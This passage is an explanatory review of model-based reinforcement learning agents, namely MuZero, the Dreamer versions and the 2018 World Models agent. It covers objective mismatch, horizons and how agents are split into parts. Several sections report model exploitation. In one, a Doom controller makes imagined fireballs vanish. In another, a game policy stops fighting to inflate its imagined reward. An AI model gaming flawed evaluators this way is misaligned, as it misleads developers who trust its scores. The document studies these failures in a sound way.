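He and colleagues then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

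Unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from different points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy unless the model evaluates it as better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

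In the last experiment, the researchers let the search plan with the model but replaced f's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They ran this search with and without guidance from the policy:

| Environment | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with the policy's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with a perfect model | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
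| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

Even in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, guided search improved on the policy much less than it did with a perfect model. He et al. think that the policy both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. When they checked this in Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller along the paths of the guided search.

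The experiment was harsher than MuZero's normal operation. When search used f's value estimates, it improved substantially on the policy in all three environments. The environments were also small, and the results in Go look better. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could search for up to about a hundred times as long as in training and still match a search with AlphaZero's perfect simulator. But the policy also guided that search, so the two findings are compatible. MuZero's model works well with the policy it was trained with, but neither study gives much reason to trust it with a very different one.

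### The 2018 World Models agent

The agent in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) is close to the opposite of MuZero. They trained its three parts, called V, M and C, one after another. For a car-racing game, they first recorded 10,000 runs of the agent acting at random.

V (for vision) learned to compress each frame to 32 numbers from which a decoder could reconstruct it. M (for memory) then learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory of what came before. Both trained without any information about the reward. C (for controller), which trained last, calculates the steering, acceleration and braking, each as a weighted sum of V's numbers and M's memory.

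V had 4,348,547 parameters, M had 422,368, and C had 867. Because C was so small, Ha and Schmidhuber could train it without gradients or a critic. They used an evolution strategy, which scores 64 versions of C on 16 runs each and creates the next 64 from what worked best. The finished agent averaged 906, above the 900 that counted as solving the task. Without M's memory, the average was 632, so C benefited a lot from M, even though M was trained without rewards.

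The separation was less complete in their other task, dodging fireballs in the game Doom. C trained entirely inside M's predictions, and M also had to predict whether the agent would die. The score was the number of steps survived, so M was predicting the event that determined the score.

Because V was trained in isolation, it reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on the walls in Doom but missed tiles on the racetrack that mattered for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested that V might capture the relevant details if it were trained together with a model that predicts rewards. However, V might then need retraining for a different task.

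### Five senses of separation

People who call the parts of an agent separately trained could mean at least five things:

- Own parameters: no other part uses the same weights.
- Own loss: training judges the part by a measure of how well it does its own job.
- Own data: the part learns from different experience than the others do.
- Own training period: the part learns while the others stay fixed.
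- No gradient from the others: no other part's loss changes its parameters.

The four agents combine these properties in different ways.

| Agent | Own parameters | Own loss | Own data | Own training period | No gradient from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models agent (2018) | Yes | Yes | Partly: V and M share recordings of random play, C learns from its own attempts | Yes | Yes |
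| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Partly: the world model learns from real experience, the actor from imagined trajectories, the critic from both | No | Mostly: the critic's loss can reach the world model |
| Dreamer 4 | Partly: small heads share one transformer | Yes | Partly: all parts use the same recordings, and the last phase adds imagined trajectories | Partly: the policy and reward heads first train along with the transformer | Except during finetuning |
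| MuZero | Partly: f contains both actor and critic | No | No | No | No |

An agent can have one kind of separation without the others. In MuZero, h, g and f have their own parameters, but every update can change all three. In Dreamer 4, the heads share a transformer, but the transformer stays frozen during the last phase of training.

"Own data" is also a matter of degree. DreamerV3's actor collects the world model's training data, whereas C in the 2018 agent had no influence on that data, which came from random actions. Random actions are enough only when they reach the important parts of the environment. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber expected to alternate between collecting data and training, which would make M's data depend on C.

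### Inspecting, replacing or limiting a part

Having its own loss is probably what most helps someone inspect a part, because the loss determines what the part's output is supposed to mean. Dreamer's decoder has to reproduce images, so its pictures show something of what the world model predicts. MuZero's predicted rewards and values are just as readable, but its hidden states have no fixed meaning. Earlier work cited by He et al. found that MuZero's predictions could differ greatly from real transitions. Separate parameters help an inspector locate the world model, but they don't make it readable.

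When the parts are trained also matters for inspection. Engineers could have tested V and M thoroughly before C existed, and the results would have stayed valid because training C didn't change either part. DreamerV3's world model keeps changing throughout training, so the results of a test done halfway through may not hold for the final network.

Even in the 2018 agent, whose parts were trained separately, only C, the last part in the chain, was easy to replace. Engineers could discard it and evolve another 867 parameters for a new task without changing V or M, because neither depended on C. But if they replaced V with a different network that compressed images equally well, its 32 output numbers would mean something else, and M and C, which were trained on the old V's output, would both stop working properly.

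The data also limit which replacements will work. A new policy may take the agent into situations the world model has rarely or never seen, as He and colleagues found with MuZero's model and later versions of the same agent's policy. Joint training isn't the only cause of this problem, since any world model that learns from its own agent's play, including DreamerV3's, could have the same weakness. However, He and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to agents with other losses.

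Replacing the reward is a different test because it changes the task but not the environment. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) added losses that trained MuZero to predict more about its observations, for example to reconstruct images. This improved its scores on new levels of 16 video games. It helped less when they trained MuZero on 45 robot-arm tasks and then tested it on tasks with new reward functions. A world model that captures more of the environment helps when the reward is replaced, but the rest of the agent still has to learn how to use it.

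Whether later training can undo a limit placed on one part of an agent depends mainly on which gradients reach that part. Suppose engineers add a penalty to stop the robot's world model from recording who is in the kitchen. In MuZero, the penalty would be one more term in the summed loss. If knowing who is in the kitchen helps to predict how long a delivery will take, the value error will push h to record it anyway, and the result will depend on which term is stronger. DreamerV3's world model has a similar conflict, because its loss includes predicting the reward. In the 2018 agent, V would be fully trained before any reward was used, and training C could not change it.

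Such a limit applies to what the part represents, and it restricts the agent's behaviour only as far as the agent needs the missing information. The 2018 agent's controller could use everything V and M provided in whatever way raised the score. In the car-racing game, the controller chose every action, and its parameters, about one in 5,500 of the agent's total, were the only ones trained on the reward.

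## One return: how the parts come to serve a single objective, and how they can fail to

Most of Dreamer, like most of the 2018 car-racing agent, isn't trained to raise the score. In DreamerV3, only the actor's loss favours high returns over low ones. The world model has a low loss when it predicts what happened, whether a robot delivered a cup or smashed it. The critic has a low loss when its estimate matches the λ-return, however small that return is.

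### Where the preference for high return enters

The actor's loss depends on the advantage, which is calculated from the outputs of the world model, the reward predictor and the critic. If the critic's estimate for holding the cup goes up, the next update makes the robot more likely to reach for the cup, even though the formula for the actor's loss hasn't changed. As long as the predictions are accurate, a policy that gets more reward in imagined rollouts also gets more in the kitchen. The agent can therefore work towards a single return even though the world model and the critic are trained only for accuracy.

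The world model and the critic don't push the agent towards behaviour that would lower their own losses, because neither loss sends a gradient to the actor, the only network whose output moves the robot. For example, if the robot stood still all day, both losses would soon be very low, since the camera image would hardly change and the return would always be 0, but nothing in training pushes the robot to do this.

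MuZero learns to choose actions with high returns through its search, which favours actions with a high average return and supplies the policy's training targets. None of its losses favours high returns directly. Without the average return in the search's scoring formula, the policy would mostly learn to reproduce its own outputs.

Separate losses can also work against each other. In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and another classifies images as real or generated. The classifier's mistakes lower the generator's loss and raise its own, so an improvement in either network makes the other's loss worse. Dreamer's actor and critic have no such conflict. If the robot starts delivering more cups, the critic's estimates will be too low until training raises them, and raising them doesn't make deliveries rarer.

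### Replacing the reward predictor

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines an environment as a reinforcement learning problem without the reward function, and a task as the problem without the rules for how states follow one another. In Dreamer, the dynamics predictor stands in for those rules and the reward predictor for the reward function. One could therefore test whether the reward predictor sets the agent's goal by replacing it, keeping the dynamics predictor, retraining the actor and critic, and checking whether the agent pursues something else.

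Suppose the robot is holding the cup five steps from the table. Continuing to the table has a value of about 0.95, and opening the gripper has a value of 0 because the cup would break. An engineer then replaces the reward predictor with one that gives 1 for a broken cup and 0 for everything else. The world model still makes the same predictions about grippers, cups and floors, but opening the gripper is now the best action, and a retrained actor will reliably drop cups.

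Without retraining, the robot's behaviour would not change, because DreamerV3's actor doesn't use the reward predictor when it acts. If the engineer retrained the actor but froze the critic, the actor would learn from a mixture of the two goals, because imagined trajectories last only 15 steps and the old critic would still assign value to deliveries beyond them.

An agent that plans at the moment of action can skip the retraining. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with PETS, an agent that uses its world model to choose among candidate action sequences. They trained world models on balancing a pole on a cart at the centre of a track, then kept the models and gave the planner reward functions with the target position elsewhere. PETS performed well when the new target was near the centre and worse when it was further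 away, where the models had seen little data. Changing the reward was therefore enough to redirect the agent within the range that the old data covered. The test was small, since the tasks differed only in where the cart had to go.

The test gives a less clear result for agents whose world model has adapted to the reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes Dreamer's world model as task-agnostic, with the actor and critic adapting it to a specific task. That is roughly right for the dynamics, but DreamerV3's reward and value gradients also shape what the model records, and the old actor chose which parts of the house the robot explored. MuZero's hidden states may omit details that a new reward depends on. An engineer might then have to retrain the world model as well, but the new reward would still direct the agent's training.

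### What search contributes to MuZero

MuZero's search supplies the policy's training targets, chooses the actions that produce the training data, and chooses actions once training is over. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of these three uses by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them.

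They ran each version ten times on each of eight tasks: three simulated control tasks (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full MuZero got 100%.

| Version | Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|---|
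| One-Step | None: looks one step ahead to make training targets | 46.7% |
| Learn | Makes training targets | 68.5% |
| Data | Chooses actions during training | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Both of these | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Both of these, and chooses actions after training | 100% |

The Learn and Data versions each gained about 20 points over One-Step, and the combination gained more than 40, so the two uses complement each other. Better targets helped more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while better data helped more in the other five tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, the Data version did best of all the versions.

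Search after training usually added little to MuZero's performance, though it was crucial in Acrobot and Go. Switching off search in a trained MuZero would therefore remove its explicit planning but, in most of these tasks, keep most of the behaviour the policy had learned from planning.

When Hamrick and colleagues limited MuZero's search to a depth of two steps during training, the agent still learned a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go. Searching longer after training didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score across seven tasks was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with the game's real simulator typically raised the score by only about 2 points.

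An experiment by Hamrick and colleagues showed a lack of coordination between the policy and the value function. They replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the probability the policy assigns it. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator and the value function was the only learned part it relied on. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest value, but this worked much worse than following the policy.

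Hamrick and colleagues inferred that the value function makes larger errors for actions the policy rarely takes. Ordinary tree search hides this weakness because the policy steers it away from those actions. He and colleagues found that MuZero's world model was similarly less accurate for unlikely action sequences. Joint training had therefore made MuZero's parts work well together in the situations the agent usually encountered, but had not made them agree everywhere.

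### Objective mismatch

A world model's average prediction error can fall while the agent gets worse at its task. Suppose the robot has stored 1,000 movements, and in 20 of them its gripper is closing on a cup. One world model predicts every position with an error of 1 cm. Another has an error of 4 cm in those 20 movements and 0.1 cm in the rest. The second model's average error is much lower, at about 0.18 cm, but if the gripper has a tolerance of 2 cm, a robot that relies on this model will miss the cup every time.

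Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch. They trained 1,000 world models for the pole-balancing task and 2,400 for half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body has to run. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to the true next states with the reward PETS earned when planning with it. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. This trend broke down when the data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear relationship on data from the whole range.

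They also looked for a model that was accurate but bad for control. They started with a model that gave PETS a reward of 176 on the pole-balancing task and changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. An optimiser searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. A small change in the model's predictions had altered the planned actions at one critical moment.

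The tampered model was accurate but led to poor control, and an experiment by Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) suggests that normal training sometimes has the same result. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, they trained a Dreamer-style world model on recordings of people landing a simulated spacecraft. They saved the model 100 times during training and had a planner attempt 20 landings with each saved version. In one run, the smoothed average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed, even though the model's error on held-out data kept falling. With a different random seed, the return kept rising.

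Smolyanskiy and Shock tested 108 statistics that they could calculate without flying the spacecraft. None reliably predicted the collapse, and they withdrew their earlier claim to have found one that did. The run still produced a useful model before it collapsed. An actor trained in imagination with that earlier version averaged 189.5 over 100 new landings, about the same as a model-free agent that had used 65 times as much data.

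In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) tested where harmful errors occur in an imagined trajectory. They had world models trained on Atari games predict the next 60 frames from recorded actions, then used a separate detector to read the rewards from those frames. They replaced some of the predicted frames with real ones and measured how much closer the total reward came to the true return. Replacing frames around the moments when the player earned a reward or the game ended removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for the same number of randomly chosen frames.

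The frames around these moments looked no worse than the others. When Liu and Tang instead replaced the frames with the largest pixel errors, they removed only 15% of the error in the return. A reward often depends on one brief event, such as a ball touching a paddle, and a model can miss it while drawing everything else correctly. The pattern held in 39 of the 44 combinations of model and data that passed their reliability checks. Boxing was an exception for one model. It predicted a return of 6.67 when the true return was 2.31, mostly because of errors at other moments.

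One remedy is to give more weight to the errors that matter for decisions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes value-aware model learning, which weights each prediction error by its effect on the value estimates. For the robot, a 4 cm error near the cup would then count far more than the same error beside the sofa. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler version that gave more weight to states near an expert's trajectory. It helped the agent learn from small datasets, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance.

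These remedies also make the world model less independent. A model trained only to predict positions has a loss that does not depend on the task, but weighting its errors by value makes the loss depend on the critic, and through the critic on the reward. MuZero goes further by training the model, value and policy with a joint loss. Designers therefore have a reason to separate the parts less if they want them to work together better.

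### Model exploitation

Training steers the policy towards world-model errors that make bad actions look good. Suppose the direct route to the table takes 15 steps and is worth 0.86, but the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can roll under the sofa and arrive in 10. The imagined shortcut is worth 0.90, so training makes the robot more likely to take it. In reality, the robot gets stuck and receives no reward. If the world model had instead wrongly predicted that a usable gap was blocked, the robot would only have missed an opportunity.

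Ha and Schmidhuber saw this problem, called model exploitation, in their 2018 World Models agent when they trained its controller, C, to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom generated by its predictive model, M. In early experiments, C found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. C received M's internal state as an input, which gave it information about the imagined game that no player of the real game would have.

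To make exploitation harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly M picks each next state. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game, where the highest possible score was 2,100 steps.

| Temperature | Average score in imagination | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
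| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so unpredictable that the controller learned less. Scores varied widely between attempts, so the exact best temperature means little, but the gap between imagined and real scores at low temperatures is far too large to be noise.

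The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation than the result at temperature 0.10, because the controller's own movements produced the error that helped it. At 0.10, the imagined monsters didn't fire whatever the agent did, so the controller didn't need to exploit an error in the model and couldn't learn to dodge.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a stricter definition, under which a world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies, such as rolling under the sofa and going round it, in the opposite order from their real returns. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal. The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference in return is large. Under a looser definition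 that ignores small differences, the paper derives a horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation.

According to the same paper, if a faulty world model leads the robot to prefer the sofa route, there is always a reward function that would lead it to make the same wrong choice between the two routes with a perfect model. An observer who saw only that preference couldn't tell whether the model or the reward was wrong. But a wrong reward can also cause mistakes that no error in the dynamics could produce.

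Short imagined trajectories give errors less time to accumulate, and some agents show little sign of exploiting them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for an agent that had learned to swing up a jointed pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short prediction horizon and replanning after every step helped. By contrast, when an actor and critic train on imagined trajectories, they learn the model's errors and keep them until later training corrects them.

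### Training on long imagined games

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested the effect of long imagined trajectories. In the game used, two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers until one team destroys the other's base. A single policy controlled all five heroes on one side and trained only inside a learned world model, in episodes of 1,400 steps. Kieto then measured how often the policy beat the game's standard opponent in real games.

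The first policies trained this way won no games. Longer episodes and a different mix of rewards raised the win rate to about a third on one side of the map. No policy won from the other side, not even the standard opponent playing against itself. Further training then made the policy much worse. In two runs, wins repeatedly rose to about 30 in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates.

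Nothing Kieto measured inside the imagined games gave a clear warning of the collapse. In one run, the correlation between imagined reward and real wins during the collapse was only 0.23. Kills and deaths in real games tracked wins much more closely, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The world model gave too much experience (points for developing a hero) for safe play, and the policy lost points whenever a hero died, so avoiding fights scored well in the imagined games.

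The world model had seemed accurate on its original training data, but on the final policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many falling towers as there really were. Kieto's two main changes were to keep training the world model on the newest policy's real games and to penalize the policy for moving away from the version that had won the most real games so far. Kieto also removed the points lost for deaths. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games on the stronger side, and the fresh data for the world model accounted for about 9 percentage points of that.

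The world model's errors still affected how the policy played. The model handled towers and movement well but missed most of the times one hero stunned another, and the policy won by destroying towers across the map, with almost no coordinated fighting. This was one game and one small model with some hand-written rules, and its imagined episodes were nearly a hundred times as long as DreamerV3's, so the collapse shouldn't be taken as typical of Dreamer. But it shows that an agent's imagined return can be a poor guide to its real performance for the very policies that training favours.

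Errors in the reward predictor can have a similar effect even if the dynamics are perfect. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived a limit on how far the imagined return can differ from the real one:

error in return ≤ (reward error) / (1 − γ) + K × (dynamics error)

Both errors on the right side of the formula are the largest possible for a single step. K is larger when small changes in the situation have large effects on the next state, the reward or the policy's action. The formula holds only if those effects don't grow too quickly from step to step, and it gives a worst-case limit. In tests, this limit was typically about 65 times the actual error.

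Small reward errors can add up in the first term. Suppose the reward predictor wrongly gives the robot 0.02 for every step in which it holds the cup. With γ at 0.99, holding the cup forever is worth 0.02 / 0.01, or 2. If the robot is five steps from the table, delivering the cup is worth about 1.05, including the mistaken rewards on the way. Training in imagination would therefore teach the robot to keep the cup. Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors do less harm if they average to zero, because they leave the average direction of the policy's updates unchanged. A steady bias changes that direction, and imagining more trajectories doesn't remove it.

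### One score, imperfectly pursued

In all of these failures, the parts of an agent were inconsistent with each other or with reality, but none was working towards a different outcome. The Doom controller survived for 2,086 of 2,100 steps in the imagined game that trained it. Kieto's policy stopped fighting because that raised its imagined score. The errors changed which behaviour training favoured, but training still pushed the policy to increase an estimate of the return. Imagination training therefore pushes the policy towards high imagined return, and towards high real return only as far as the world model and reward predictor are right.

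Policies are not always trained only to increase return. DreamerV3's actor also gets a small bonus for varied actions. Kieto's policy had the penalty for moving away from an earlier version, but real wins determined which version that was, so the penalty served the same objective. Dreamer 4 is a better counterexample, because its policy is penalized for departing from an imitation of human players, which limits how far the agent changes to increase return. But its designers added that penalty to the policy's loss, and a more modular agent without it would not have the limit.

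Poor coordination limits what an agent can achieve, as when a robot gets stuck under the sofa, but it is an unreliable safeguard. Nobody chose that limit, and it's hard to know in advance where it will apply. Developers also have good reason to remove it. Kieto did so by collecting new data wherever the policy went, and the resulting agent pursued the same objective more successfully.

A world model on its own has no preference for high return. The car-racing agent's V and M would have predicted a crash as readily as a perfect lap. A company could use such a model only to predict what would happen if a robot took a certain action, and have a person decide what to do with the prediction. This system would lack a preference for high return because it has no actor or planner, not because its parts were trained separately.

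Adding the missing parts can also be easy once a good world model exists. The car-racing agent needed only 867 more parameters, trained on the score. Lambert and colleagues didn't have to train anything to give their pole-balancing agent a new target, since the planner could use the old world model with a different reward function. In both cases, the complete agent worked towards a goal even though its world model had none. Whether a trained policy adopts the reward as its own goal is a separate question.

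## Long horizons: how far ahead these agents act

DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps at a time. It has also found diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Either number could pass for how far ahead the agent acts, and so could its effective horizon or the length of an episode. Hafner and colleagues had DreamerV3 act 20 times a second, which gives these four lengths:

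| Length | What it measures | DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps simulated | How far the world model predicts in training | 15 | 0.75 seconds |
| Effective horizon | How far away a reward can be and still count noticeably | About 333 | 17 seconds |
| Episode length | How long the agent has before the game restarts | Up to 36,000 | 30 minutes |
| Length of the task achieved | How long it takes to bring about the result | About 24,000 for a human player | 20 minutes |

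Thanks to bootstrapping, the 15 simulated steps don't limit how far away a reward can be. The effective horizon is a stricter limit. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 both use a discount factor of 0.997, so the weight of a reward shrinks as follows:

| Delay in steps | Game time | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 seconds | 95% |
| 231 | 12 seconds | 50% |
| 333 | 17 seconds | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 5% |
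| 20,000 | 17 minutes | 8 parts in 10²⁷ |

Suppose that collecting spare wood for 20 seconds at the start of a game would double the agent's chance of finding a diamond 20,000 steps later. This 400-step delay would reduce the value of the next reward by about 70%, while the better chance of a diamond would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the return. An agent that maximised this return exactly would skip the wood.

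A reward with a tiny weight can still matter. If the diamond were the only reward in the game, the actions that led to it soonest would still have the highest values, and an agent with a perfect critic could choose them. Real critics make errors far larger than those values. DreamerV3's actor also gets a bonus for varied actions, with a weight of 0.0003, and discounting shrinks a reward of 1 to that size after about 2,700 steps, or a little over two minutes. Dreamer 4's policy loss uses only the sign of an advantage, but the sign is unreliable if the critic's error is larger than the true difference in value between two actions. In practice, both agents probably need rewards much closer than the diamond.

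### DreamerV3: twelve milestones and no instructions

To get a diamond, a Minecraft player has to chop wood, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, mine and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then search deep underground. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world.

In each episode, DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Its reward also fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each one it recovered. The list of items comes from MineRL, an earlier series of competitions.

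These rewards don't cover every necessary step. For example, an iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, but only the first ingot earns a reward. The agent was not told the order of the items. It received a list of the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, so it didn't have to remember which milestones it had passed.

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in Minecraft ten times from scratch, without human data and with its default settings. Every run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the three model-free agents they also trained found a diamond, although several got as far as the iron pickaxe. DreamerV3's average return at 100 million steps was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO.

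Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. That rate is compatible with every run finding one, because 100 million steps contain at least 2,700 episodes. The game was somewhat easier than the one people play. A single action could craft an item, and the researchers used an earlier study's block-breaking setting because an actor that samples each action separately would struggle to hold a key down for long.

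### Dreamer 4: a list of subtasks

Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings and had to craft items through Minecraft's menus with a mouse and keyboard. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory.

Its 20 training tasks include all twelve of DreamerV3's milestones and smaller steps such as placing a crafting table or using a stone pickaxe. The reward head learned a separate reward for each task from event labels in the recordings.

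During the test, the researchers also gave Dreamer 4 its subtasks in order, using a fixed list of 25 prompts, each with a quantity. The list starts with ten logs, twenty planks and one crafting table, continues through the three pickaxes, and ends with mining diamonds for the rest of the episode. The agent had to fill in a few missing steps. For example, to make the three iron ingots on the list, it has to place the furnace and find fuel, which no prompt mentions.

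The test compared Dreamer 4 with several agents trained by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded actions. One of them, OpenAI's VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of web videos, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 had. Another started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. The table shows the percentage of episodes that reached each item, and how long Dreamer 4 took when it succeeded.

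| Item | VPT | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagination training | Dreamer 4 | Minutes taken by Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 2.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 4.4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 5.0 |
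| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 6.7 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 9.9 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 | 11.0 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

Imagination training made almost no difference up to the stone pickaxe, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Only the fully trained agent found diamonds, in seven of the 1,000 episodes. Those successes took 20.7 minutes on average, or nearly 25,000 actions.

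The comparison with VPT is uneven because VPT had no prompts. But the missing prompts don't fully explain VPT's score of zero, since a cloning agent that also had no prompts, trained from scratch on the same recordings as Dreamer 4, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes. OpenAI had also trained a version of VPT further with 194,000 hours of play in the game itself, and that version obtained diamonds.

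### How much of the pursuit was the agent's own

The same experiment roughly shows how much the prompts helped. One agent used Dreamer 4's pretrained world model and learned by cloning, but received no tasks. It made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% for the version with tasks. For the stone pickaxe, the figures were 38.4% and 89.4%. Knowing the task therefore made a bigger difference to the iron pickaxe rate than imagination training did. The agent without tasks also trained without them, so the gap isn't purely due to the prompts at test time. Nobody tested imagination training without tasks.

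The prompts probably also made up for Dreamer 4's short memory. The network can use only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If it finished a stone pickaxe a minute ago, the only evidence of this is what is on the screen now. The list of prompts tracks progress outside the network.

Even with milestones, the rewards were so far apart that discounting removed most of their weight. Most items in the table come about a minute after the one before, and a reward one minute away keeps only 3% of its weight. The diamond comes more than seven minutes after the iron pickaxe, so at the time of the pickaxe its reward keeps about three trillionths of its weight. These gaps are approximate because the average time for each item covers a different set of successful episodes.

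The search for the diamond is also the longest part of the task without an intermediate reward or a change of subtask. Dreamer 4 found roughly one diamond for every forty episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, although it had an average of more than 46 minutes left after making the pickaxe. The short horizon may not be the main reason for this low rate, because diamonds are rare and deep underground, and an agent with a 9.6-second memory could easily search the same tunnels twice.

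In Dreamer 4's case, people supplied the plan and the agent carried out the steps. Hafner and colleagues list "automatically discovering goals to break up long tasks" as future work. DreamerV3 deserves more credit because it had to find out by trial and error what each milestone required and in which order to reach them. The milestones alone don't explain its success, since the model-free agents had the same ones, and PPO also used the same discount factor.

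People chose those milestones because they are steps toward obtaining a diamond. An agent that responds only to rewards within the next couple of minutes can complete a 20-minute task if it is rewarded for each step along the way. Neither experiment tested an agent rewarded only for the diamond, so neither shows that the agent was pursuing a diamond when it chopped its first log.

An agent with a short effective horizon may still carry out long tasks if its rewards form a chain, so completing a task of 24,000 actions is weak evidence that an agent pursues distant outcomes. Engineers who rely on the discount factor for safety, to keep an agent's activities brief, would also have to check for such chains.

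### MuZero: the final result at full weight

In Go, chess and shogi, Schrittwieser and colleagues rewarded MuZero only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Capturing a piece gave no reward. The discount factor γ was 1, so the formula 1/(1 − γ) gives no finite effective horizon, and every position in a won game had the same value target as the winning move.

MuZero's play in Go is a clearer case of an agent acting for a distant result, though the distance is much shorter than in Minecraft. A game of Go often takes around 200 moves, and even with a discount factor of 0.997, a result 200 moves away would keep 55% of its weight. Self-play also helps MuZero learn, because one side wins every game that isn't a draw, so even a beginner's games contain both successes and failures. An agent that chops wood at random in Minecraft would practically never find a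 diamond to learn from.

In Atari games, MuZero used bootstrapped value targets and a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. It chose an action every fourth frame, and a game could last 108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions. The three functions and the five-step predictions in training were the same as in Go. Designers could therefore make the horizon unlimited by changing the discount factor and the value target, without changing how the agent is divided into parts.

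### Why errors grow with distance

World models rarely simulate thousands of steps, because each prediction becomes the input for the next one and so do its errors. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, set out a standard limit on this compounding error:

error after K steps ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

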